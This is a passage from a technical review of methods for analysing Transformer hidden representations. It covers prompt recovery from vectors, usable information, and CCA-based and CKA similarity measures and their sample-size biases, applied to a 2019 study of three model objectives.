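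The growing distances may reflect longer vectors rather than better separation of prompts in higher layers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports similar tests on Llama and Qwen models, in which the vectors grew longer with depth. Once corrected for length, the separation stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. No collisions occurred at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits a few appeared, mostly in deeper layers.

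If every prompt has its own vectors, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this one token at a time. In a left-to-right model, the first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps the first token fixed and does the same for the second. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, including ten made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, using gradients to decide which candidates to try first. Trying them in random order took more than an hour. The algorithm needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector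 alone.

### What follows for the 2019 curves

In a left-to-right model, the vector at *dog* in *my dog is hairy* is the same as the last vector of the prompt *my dog*, because later words cannot affect it. The theorem therefore covers every position in a sentence. Von Strauss extended it to every layer at which at least some weights keep all the prompts apart. If the vector $h_i^l$ determines the whole prompt $x_1, \ldots, x_i$, it also determines the last token of that prompt, so

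$$H(x_i \mid h_i^l) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(x_i; h_i^l) = H(x_i)$$

at every layer $l$. For 1,000 words whose frequencies are proportional to $1/r$, the true MI would be about 7.5 bits from bottom to top.

This step from prompts to single tokens is an inference, not a result that Nikolaou and colleagues or von Strauss state. The same reasoning applies to the other tokens. The vector also determines the previous token, so its true MI with that token cannot fall either. Because the vector is equivalent to the prompt, its true MI with the next token equals the prompt's own MI with that token, and stays constant from the first layer that separates all prompts through the last layer.

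Nikolaou and colleagues draw a related conclusion about the information bottleneck. They argue that if a network preserves its input throughout, its learning cannot consist purely of compression from layer to layer.

The inference may not hold for the 2019 models, because the proof requires smooth activation functions. All 18 recent models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed have them, but the Transformer base design that Voita and colleagues followed uses ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. Two different negative inputs therefore give the same output, and small changes to the weights do not separate them. The residual connection still carries the old vector past the neuron, so two different vectors are unlikely to become identical. Von Strauss expects ReLU networks to behave in much the same way as smooth ones but does not include them in the formal result.

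The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues also assumes that attention runs only to the left, while the masked model and the translation encoder read in both directions. The smoothness argument does not obviously depend on direction, but their proof does not cover the two-directional case. When a mask symbol or a random word has replaced a token, the argument cannot apply to the original token, because it is missing from the input and the vector can contain only what the context suggests about it.

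### Present but hard to read

Even if a vector determines the prompt, that information is of little use to a later layer that cannot extract it. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text can be recovered by training decoders to reconstruct it from the final vector of its last token. With texts of 16 tokens, the decoders recovered 40% of the tokens from BERT large and about 35% from small Llama and Qwen models. With 512 tokens, they recovered between 5% and 6%. Decoder weakness does not fully explain the low recovery, because a new decoder recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens from a small Transformer that Badger had trained to reproduce its whole input, compared with 5.0% from a Transformer of the same size trained on next-token prediction.

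Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token because they had a vector for each position and could run the model to check each guess. How much information someone can get out of a vector evidently depends on what else they have to work with.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this dependence into the definition of information. Their illustration is an encrypted message that reveals an opponent's plans. The message has high MI with the plans, since unlimited computation could break the code, but it is worthless to a reader who can't. They therefore specify a set $V$ of prediction rules that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. For a word $w$ and a vector $h$, the remaining uncertainty is that of the best rule in the set:

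$$H_V(w \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f_h(w)\right],$$

where $f_h(w)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the word after seeing the vector. Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without the vector:

$$I_V(h \to w) = H_V(w \mid \varnothing) - H_V(w \mid h).$$

If $V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary MI. If $V$ is limited, usable information can fall while MI stays the same. It can also rise through computation alone, as when someone decrypts a message, so it does not satisfy the data-processing inequality.

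Suppose that $w$ is 1 for *dog* and −1 for *cat*, and that $c$ is 1 if the word is the subject of its sentence and −1 if it is the object. All four combinations are equally likely. The table compares three ways of storing $w$ and $c$ in a vector of two numbers. One reader applies a linear classifier to the vector, while the other sees only which of two k-means clusters it belongs to.

| Vector | True MI with the word | Usable by a linear classifier | Usable from two clusters |
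|---|---|---|---|
| $(w,\ 0.1c)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $(0.1w,\ c)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $(wc,\ 0.1c)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In $(0.1w, c)$, the distances between vectors depend mostly on the word's role in the sentence. K-means therefore puts subjects in one cluster and objects in the other, and each cluster is half *dog* and half *cat*. A linear classifier can still identify the word from the first number. In $(wc, 0.1c)$, the first number is positive for *dog* as a subject and for *cat* as an object, and no straight line separates the two words, but multiplying the two numbers recovers the word.

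A Transformer can easily produce the change from $(w, 0.1c)$ to $(0.1w, c)$. The residual connection keeps the old vector while attention adds increasing amounts of context to it, so the part that identifies the word becomes relatively small.

The clustering estimate of Voita and colleagues is a form of usable information. The best predictor given only the cluster number assigns each word its frequency in that cluster, and the usable information is then exactly the MI between word and cluster. A falling curve therefore shows that the word has become harder to recover from the coarse position of its vector. The comparison between layers is slightly loose because k-means forms new clusters at each layer, so the predictor changes along with the vectors.

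Probing results on more recent language models fit this reading. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that a word's identity is easy to read in early layers and harder in later ones, while its inflection, such as tense or number, stays readable throughout. If the vector determines the prompt, true MI would be constant across layers for both, so the difference must come from how the layers arrange the information.

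A fall in readable identity also does not mean that a vector holds less useful information overall. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method by Hewitt and colleagues that keeps the two separate. The usual comparison trains one probe on a token's starting vector and another on its vector at a higher layer. This penalizes the higher layer for any word identity that is no longer readable, even if it has added useful context. Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the second probe both vectors and measured how much the higher layer added. For properties such as part of speech, deeper layers added more than separate probes had indicated.

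### Looking at a vector's neighbours

Voita and colleagues checked their MI curves with a nearest-neighbour test, which directly measures which vectors lie close together. For token identity, the test mixed a word's occurrences with those of ten words that the model might confuse with it, chosen because their starting vectors lay closest to its own. Voita and colleagues picked these ten words separately for each model, so the test did not use exactly the same alternatives for all three models.

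The test should agree with the MI estimate if both track how the vectors are arranged. Their agreement does not show that information has disappeared, because occurrences of a word may no longer be close together, as with *dog* in $(0.1w, c)$, while the word remains fully recoverable from each vector.

Voita and colleagues used the same idea for other properties:

| Property | Measurement for each occurrence |
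|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | Average difference in position between the occurrence and its five nearest neighbours |
| Adjacent words | Share of nearest neighbours with the same word on the left, or on the right |
| CCG supertag | Share of nearest neighbours with the same tag, or with the same left or right part of it |

These tests use occurrences of just one word, so only its position and context can make its vectors differ. If the vectors of *it* group by the preceding word, for example, that word affects how the layer represents *it*.

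The results need to be compared with what randomly chosen neighbours would give. In sentences of 30 tokens, with occurrences spread evenly over all positions, random neighbours would be about 10 positions apart. For adjacent words and supertags, chance agreement depends on the word. If *the* follows half of all occurrences of *of*, two random occurrences will both have *the* on the right a quarter of the time. A score for adjacent words therefore can't be compared with a score for supertags. But all three models processed the same occurrences, so chance agreement is the same for every model and layer, and differences between the curves come from the vectors.

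CCG supertags are built from basic categories, such as $N$ for a noun, $NP$ for a noun phrase and $S$ for a sentence. A word tagged $X/Y$ becomes an $X$ when it finds a $Y$ on its right, and a word tagged $X\backslash Y$ becomes an $X$ when it finds a $Y$ on its left. In simplified form, the tags for *my dog ate the cake* are:

| my | dog | ate | the | cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $NP/N$ | $N$ | $(S\backslash NP)/NP$ | $NP/N$ | $N$ |

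*The* combines with *cake* on its right to form a noun phrase, as *my* does with *dog*. *Ate* combines with *the cake* on its right to form $S\backslash NP$, a phrase that still needs a subject. That phrase then combines with *my dog* on its left to form a sentence.

In the shorter sentence *my dog ate*, the verb has no object and its tag is $S\backslash NP$. Only the right part of the tag differs between the two sentences. A left-to-right model has processed only *my dog ate* in both cases when it computes the vector at *ate*, so the two vectors are identical at every layer and no test on them could distinguish the tags. Voita and colleagues therefore scored the left and right parts of the tag separately. They took the tags from an automatic tagger, so some will be wrong, but the errors are the same for all three models.

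## Canonical correlation: comparing two layers or two models

Mutual information and nearest-neighbour tests describe one layer at a time, so Voita and colleagues used a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how different two models are at the same layer and how much a model's vectors change from one layer to the next. CCA finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that are most correlated with each other.

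### Why the coordinates do not match

Each of the 512 numbers in a token's vector is the output of one neuron, and the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights that the next layer applies to them, swaps two coordinates of every vector but doesn't change the network's output. Training from different random starts can produce either order. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, note that neurons are hard to pair up even between networks with the same task. The 2019 models started from the same weights, so some alignment may have survived training, but it isn't guaranteed.

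Swapping neurons is only the simplest case. If the next layer multiplies the vectors $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW.$$

Multiplying a layer's token vectors $X$ by an invertible matrix $A$ can rotate them, stretch them or mix their coordinates, but the next layer can use $XA$ as well as $X$ if its weights are adjusted to match. Two models can therefore represent the same features in coordinates that look unrelated, and subtracting one model's vectors from the other's would mostly measure the choice of coordinates.

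Morcos and colleagues trained five image-recognition networks on correct labels and five on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. By a CCA measure, the later layers were more similar across the networks trained on correct labels than across the memorising networks. Cosine and Euclidean distances did not reveal this difference.

### Centring, whitening and singular values

Let two models read the same $n$ tokens. The matrix $X$ has one row per token and one column per neuron of one model, and $Y$ holds the other model's vectors for the same tokens in the same order. Centring subtracts each column's average, so that only differences between tokens remain. CCA then looks for weights $w$ and $s$ that make the combinations $Xw$ and $Ys$ correlate as strongly as possible:

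$$\rho = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{XY}\, s}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{XX}\, w}\,\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma_{YY}\, s}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices within each model, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ contains the covariances between the two models' neurons.

Whitening simplifies the denominator. It transforms each set of vectors so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. Substituting $w = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}u$ and $s = \Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}v$ gives

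$$\rho = \frac{u^\top M v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad M = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

The maximum of this expression is the largest singular value of $M$. Each later singular value is the highest correlation possible between combinations that are uncorrelated with those already found. Two layers with 512 neurons each have 512 canonical correlations, all between 0 and 1.

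Take three independent features $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with variance 1. A lower layer holds the vector $(3a, b)$ and an upper layer holds $(a, 3c)$. The only covariance between the layers is 3, between $3a$ and $a$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac13\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

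The canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The 1 comes from $a$, which both layers contain, and the 0 comes from $b$, which is only in the lower layer, and $c$, which is only in the upper. Because of whitening, the correlations do not reflect that $a$ dominates the lower layer but is only a small part of the upper.

### From many correlations to one number

The plain mean of the canonical correlations is 0.5 in the example. In real networks, it gives the dominant directions no more weight than those in which the vectors barely vary. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) therefore dropped the low-variance directions before comparing. Their method, singular vector CCA, keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to cover a fixed share of the total variance, such as 99%, then applies CCA to them and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues used it to show that the layers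 of a network settle into their final form from the bottom up. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses a version that transforms the correlations and sums them instead of averaging them.

The SVCCA result can depend heavily on the variance threshold. In the example, $a$ accounts for 90% of the variance in the lower layer and $c$ for 90% in the upper. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps every direction and gives 0.5. With a threshold of 90%, it keeps only $a$ in the lower layer and only $c$ in the upper, and gives 0, although both layers contain $a$. Rescaling individual neurons can also change which directions pass the threshold, which is why *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) warns that SVCCA lacks the invariance of plain CCA.

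Morcos and colleagues replaced the cut-off with weights. They first tested whether all directions matter equally, using image-recognition networks and recurrent language models, which process a text word by word. When they compared a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end, many of the canonical correlations kept changing well after performance had levelled off. They then compared the layer early in training with the layer halfway through, and picked out the 100 directions that agreed best and the 100 that agreed worst. The 100 best stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 worst soon lost their correlation with the layer. They concluded that the stable directions carry the signal and the unstable ones are probably noise. That the network does not need the unstable directions is an inference, because the experiment measured only stability.

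Their measure, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original vectors. Let $x_j$ be the column of values that neuron $j$ takes over all tokens, and let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical combination $Xw_i$, scaled to length one. Then

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k}, \qquad \text{PWCCA} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i.$$

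The PWCCA distance is one minus this value. In an artificial test, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of representations that shared some dimensions and differed in the rest. As the proportion of shared dimensions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the common part, while PWCCA stayed nearly constant. SVCCA's results were between those two.

In the example, the lower layer's weights for $a$ and $b$ are in the ratio 3 to 1, so PWCCA is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75$. Most of the lower layer is still linearly recoverable from the upper layer, so little has been lost. The measure is not symmetric, however. The upper layer's weights for $a$ and $c$ are in the ratio 1 to 3, which lowers PWCCA to 0.25 and shows that much has been added that is not linearly recoverable from the lower layer. Voita and colleagues do not specify which layer supplied the weights, so a large PWCCA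 distance between adjacent layers could reflect either loss or gain.

### What linear comparison leaves out

Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear change to either set of vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should not ignore all such changes. A later layer could undo one by adjusting its weights, but training is sensitive to scale. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different starting weights have similar dominant directions, so the distances between examples are similar too. A measure with full linear invariance cannot distinguish two networks that agree only in their dominant directions from two that agree only in their lowest-variance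 ones.

PWCCA is a partial exception because its weights depend on scale. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* calls it exactly invariant, while Kornblith and colleagues list it as not invariant. The example supports Kornblith and colleagues. If the lower layer changes from $(3a, b)$ to $(a, b)$, the canonical correlations stay at 1 and 0, but the weights become equal and PWCCA drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Scale still has no effect when all the canonical correlations are 1, because every weighting then gives the same average.

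The alternative that Kornblith and colleagues propose, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares relations between tokens. For every pair of tokens, it takes the dot product of their centred vectors in one model and checks whether the other model has a similar pattern of dot products. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

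where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, but it does respond when one direction grows relative to another.

The measures can disagree completely. In the table, $w$ (*dog* or *cat*) and $c$ (subject or object) are the two features from the earlier clustering example. The PWCCA weights come from the lower layer.

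| Lower layer | Upper layer | Mean canonical correlation | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3a,\ b)$ | $(a,\ 3c)$, with $c$ independent of $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| $(w,\ 0.1c)$ | $(0.1w,\ c)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| $(w,\ 0.1c)$ | $(wc,\ 0.1c)$ | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The PWCCA distance from $(w, 0.1c)$ to $(0.1w, c)$ is zero because the upper layer is a linear transformation of the lower. But the clusters change completely, and the clustering estimate of mutual information with the word falls from 1 bit to 0. The PWCCA distance from $(w, 0.1c)$ to $(wc, 0.1c)$ is 0.91, although the word remains fully recoverable. PWCCA distance can therefore be zero even when a rearrangement changes the MI estimate, the 2019 study's other main measure, and a large distance does not mean that a vector has lost or gained information.

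Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures by training ten copies of an image-recognition network from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA found that layer 99.3% of the time, while PWCCA found it 11.1% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among nine layers. This result contributed to a shift towards CKA, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded by CKA for comparing networks with different starting weights.

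The same test came out very differently for Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-German translation models and compared their encoders on 75,804 tokens. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward steps, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. They tested the vectors at four points within each sublayer:

| Vectors taken after | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
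|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Rescaling of each neuron | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| Attention or feed-forward step | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| Residual addition | 87.0% | 73.6% |

PWCCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points, including the residual addition, whose output goes to the next sublayer. The failure on image networks is therefore weak evidence against the 2019 results, which come from a similar architecture trained on similar text. But the Transformer experiment also confirmed the objection about scale. After the rescaling step, CKA revealed a regular difference between attention and feed-forward sublayers that was consistent across the ten models. Measures based on plain CCA cannot detect this difference because they do not change when individual neurons are rescaled.

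### Similarity by chance

CCA chooses its combinations to maximise correlation, so with few tokens it can find high correlations even in unrelated data. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a model has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, any measure unchanged by all invertible linear transformations is useless. If $n$ tokens have linearly independent vectors, some invertible matrix turns them into any other $n$ linearly independent vectors. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can become $(5,2)$ and $(1,3)$, or any other pair that does not lie on one line through the origin. The measure must give all these sets of vectors the same score, so with 512 dimensions and 512 tokens it could not distinguish a trained model from a random one.

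Chance similarity is also considerable when there are more tokens than dimensions. After centring, the values of one neuron over $n$ tokens form a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The $d$ neurons of an unrelated model span a $d$-dimensional part of that space. On average, a random vector has a share of $d/(n-1)$ of its squared length in that part. For two unrelated models of equal width, this gives

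$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i^2\right] = \frac{d}{n-1}.$$

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that for independent vectors whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared covariances between the two sets add up to $d_x d_y/(n-1)$ on average. If both widths are $d$, dividing by $d$ gives the same $d/(n-1)$. Their formula does not apply directly to CCA, which whitens with covariances estimated from the sample, but the geometric argument leads to the same value.

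Chance also inflates real similarity. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula turns it into the share of one model's variance that a linear regression on the other model explains. Regression has a well-known small-sample bias: the unexplained share shrinks by a factor of about $1 - d/(n-1)$. With 512 dimensions, the effect is:

| Tokens | Mean squared correlation of unrelated models | Share explained in the sample if the true share is 60% |
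|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 64% |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 60% |

PWCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, so its chance level is numerically higher. For 100,000 tokens, the mean correlation between unrelated models can be as high as the square root of 0.005, or about 0.07. The figures also assume that the tokens are independent. Tokens from the same sentence share a context, and many are occurrences of the same few words, so 100,000 running tokens provide less information than 100,000 independent samples.

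*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade et al., 2026) measured the effect on independent random vectors, varying the number of samples at 500 dimensions and the number of dimensions at 1,000 samples. The scores of SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so in some settings unrelated data looked almost perfectly aligned. CKA therefore does not solve the sample-size problem. In another test, 2% of the points were moved far away from the rest. With large enough shifts, CKA fell almost to zero, while SVCCA and PWCCA declined much less.

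Soares and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their later experiments because the calculations were numerically unstable. The likely cause is whitening, which divides each direction by its standard deviation. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 grows a thousandfold, along with any rounding error in it. When there are barely more samples than dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the sample. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the variances before whitening. *VFold* (2026), which uses CCA to align stored attention vectors in neighbouring layers of a Llama model, adds 0.0001 and reports stable results.

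Similarity scores can also be too low. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) examines comparisons between artificial networks and brain recordings, which cover only a small sample of the brain's neurons. Sampling so few neurons distorts the main directions of variation, so CCA and CKA underestimate the true similarity. The 2019 comparisons avoid this bias because they use all 512 neurons on both sides.

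### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by estimating it from the data:

1. Compute the similarity of the two sets of vectors.
2. Shuffle the rows of one set, so that each token's vector in one model is paired with a random token's vector in the other, and compute the similarity again.
3. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value about 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$.
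5. Set the score to zero if it does not exceed $\tau$, and otherwise rescale it so that a perfect match remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.17 with a threshold of 0.52, but stays at about 0.60 with a threshold of 0.01. Shuffling keeps each model's vectors intact and breaks only the link between the models, so the method needs no assumption about how the vectors are distributed. It does assume that the rows are interchangeable. If the rows come in groups, as tokens do in sentences, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling in a way that preserves the groups.

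Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues also correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers, finding the best match again, and comparing the original best score with the best scores from the shuffled data.

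They used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that neural networks represent the world increasingly alike as they improve, even when one processes images and another text. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with matching texts. Some pairs had eight times as many dimensions as samples. Before calibration, similarity measured by linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the quality of the language model. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and the calibrated scores did not increase systematically with model size. For a version of CKA that already corrects for sample size, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero.

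A measure based on neighbours, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, kept its trend. Its correlation with model quality was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. By chance, two models share $k/(n-1)$ of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours, whatever the width of the vectors. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, this is about 1%. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Calibration removed most of the evidence that overall geometry converges as models improve. Gröger and colleagues propose instead that models converge on which items are close together.

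Their PWCCA results need some care because they weight each direction by the summed absolute values of its canonical combination, whereas Morcos and colleagues use its inner products with the neurons. The summed absolute values do not depend on the scale of the original neurons. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the same distribution, the summed version gives about 0.5 for the example from either side, while the Morcos formula gives 0.75 from one side and 0.25 from the other.

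### Which 2019 comparisons are safe

The safest comparison is between two models at the same layer. Voita and colleagues used 512-dimensional vectors for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in 5,000 sentences. Even if dependence between tokens made them equivalent to only 20,000 independent samples, the chance level of the squared correlations would be below 0.03. All the models have the same width and process the same tokens, so any remaining bias should be similar for every pair. Voita and colleagues also avoided the inflation that comes from searching for the best match, because they compared only matching layers.

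They also compared models with the same objective but different starting weights. This provides a baseline, because such models also differ from each other. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, the later layers stayed well apart even when all networks had learned the same correct labels. Changing the objective moved the vectors much further than changing the starting weights, so neither chance nor ordinary variation between training runs explains the difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the direction of attention.

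Results from comparing adjacent layers of one model are equally unlikely to be due to chance, but they are harder to interpret. Voita and colleagues treat the PWCCA distance as the amount of information that tokens receive at a layer. As the examples with *dog* and *cat* show, the distance can be zero when the clusters change completely, and large when a layer only recombines existing information. It is safer to read the distance as how much of one layer a linear function of the other fails to capture.

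The comparisons between groups of tokens, such as frequent and rare ones, are the least reliable. Voita and colleagues report using more than 100,000 tokens in their experiments generally, but they do not list the size of each group. If every group is that large, the sample-size bias is negligible. If the group of rare tokens is much smaller, the bias would make those tokens appear to change less than they do. This could contribute to the finding that rare tokens change less than frequent ones in the left-to-right model and the translation encoder. It could not explain why rare tokens change more than frequent ones in the upper layers of the masked model.

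Centring causes another problem, whatever the size of the groups. If a group contained only occurrences of *the*, subtracting the average would remove everything they share, including most of the word's identity. The remaining differences would come from position and context, which attention changes at every layer. In a group of thousands of different rare words, much of the variation comes from word identity, which the residual connection carries upward. PWCCA could then show more change for frequent tokens even if attention added equally large vectors to both groups.

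The influence measurements are less prone to this problem. Voita and colleagues stopped the other tokens in a sentence from attending to a chosen token at one layer, then compared the other tokens' vectors with and without the block. The chosen tokens differ in frequency, but the compared vectors belong to the other tokens, which include words of all kinds. Both sets of vectors also come from the same trained model, so their coordinates already match. A direct measure, such as the average length of the difference between each token's two vectors, would therefore also work and could be used to check the PWCCA results.

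## How much tokens change and influence one another

### Distances between the models

Voita and colleagues compared their models layer by layer using PWCCA distance, which is zero when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other. Models trained with different objectives were much further apart than models trained with the same objective from different random starting weights. This was true even though the models with different objectives had the same starting weights, which should have helped keep them similar.

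The translation encoder and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Voita and colleagues say this may be because both read the whole sentence and both have to focus on the token at each position. The masked model has to reconstruct that token, and the translation decoder has to translate it.

The left-to-right model differs from the translation encoder in both objective and context, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Training a translation encoder that attends only to the left would help, because it would keep the objective and change only the context. Vectors that stayed close to those of the ordinary encoder would favour the objective as the explanation, while vectors that moved towards those of the left-to-right model would favour the missing context.

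### Change from one layer to the next

The distance between successive layers shrinks steadily from bottom to top in the translation encoder, but not in the left-to-right and masked models. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the fact that those two models must predict a token at the top layer. A model that first takes in context and then forms a prediction has to discard information irrelevant to that prediction, which involves large changes. The translation encoder predicts no token itself, so it can keep making smaller and smaller refinements.

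Vectors grow longer with depth in Llama and Qwen models, but such growth is unlikely to explain the steady decline in the 2019 networks, which rescale every vector after each addition.

Two recent studies compared successive layers in much larger models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) measured the cosine between a token's vectors at different layers in LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have almost the same architecture. LLaDA is a masked model that is trained with a varying share of the text hidden and writes by filling in masks over several steps. Llama is a left-to-right model. In LLaDA, the early layers were nearly identical, even when more than 15 layers apart. In Llama, the early layers were distinct and the later ones more alike.

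Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, also found that LLaDA's vectors barely change direction in the lower layers. The cosine similarity between vectors in successive layers stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. The left-to-right model Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. When Goel and colleagues skipped six of LLaDA's 32 layers, it kept 94% of its score on a school mathematics test. Qwen2.5 kept only 42% when they skipped four.

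These results suggest that a masked model does much of its processing near the top, but they are hard to compare with the 2019 curves. Conzelmann and colleagues traced much of LLaDA's similarity to a single coordinate that is very large for every token through the first half of the network. Such a coordinate can hide changes in the others. If a vector changes from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$, the cosine is still 0.98, even though the second coordinate has changed sign. PWCCA subtracts each coordinate's average first, so a coordinate that is the same for all tokens has no effect on it.

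When Conzelmann and colleagues excluded the large coordinate from the comparison, LLaDA's layers looked less alike, but still more alike than Llama's. LLaDA also depends on this coordinate. Setting it to zero reduced accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems from 83% to 0%, while removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered its accuracy by only four percentage points.

Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, one with masking and one without, to isolate the effect of the objective. They conclude that the masked diffusion objective causes the layer pattern. But models like LLaDA attend in both directions, so the direction of attention may again explain part of the difference.

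Starting weights from a trained model can matter more than the 2019 comparison suggests. Dream-7B started with Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained further with a diffusion objective. Goel and colleagues found that its representations still changed across layers in almost the same way as Qwen2.5's.

### Measuring one token's change and influence

Voita and colleagues also asked which tokens take in the most from others and which have the most effect on others. They call the first quantity change and measure it for a group of tokens, such as all tokens in a certain frequency range:

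1. Run whole sentences through the model.
2. Collect the group's vectors at layer $l$ and at layer $l+1$.
3. Compute the PWCCA distance between the two sets.

Influence requires a second run of the model:

1. Run a sentence as usual and keep the vectors of all tokens except the chosen one at layer $l$.
2. Run it again, unchanged up to layer $l-1$, but stop the other tokens from attending to the chosen token at layer $l$.
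3. Compute the PWCCA distance between the other tokens' vectors in the two runs.

In *my dog is hairy*, the influence of *dog* at layer 3 is how much the representations of *my*, *is* and *hairy* change when they cannot attend to *dog* at that layer. These representations may still contain information about *dog* from layers 1 and 2, so the measure covers only the effect of a single layer.

Blocking a token also raises the weights of the remaining tokens, because attention weights must add up to one. If *hairy* gives *dog* a weight of 0.5, *is* a weight of 0.3 and itself a weight of 0.2, blocking *dog* raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Part of the measured influence of *dog* therefore comes from the larger weights of *is* and *hairy*.

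A later method called Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), avoids this problem. It leaves all the weights as they are and replaces only the vector that *dog* passes on with zeros. The influence of token $j$ on token $i$ is then the cosine distance

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output of the layer for token $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the contribution of token $j$.

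In a left-to-right model, a full stop at the end of a sentence has no later tokens to influence. If the measurement included the tokens before it, very frequent tokens such as the full stop would score low partly because of their position. This problem does not affect the translation encoder or the masked model.

### Frequent and rare tokens

The three models differ in how change and influence depend on frequency:

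| | Translation encoder | Left-to-right model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
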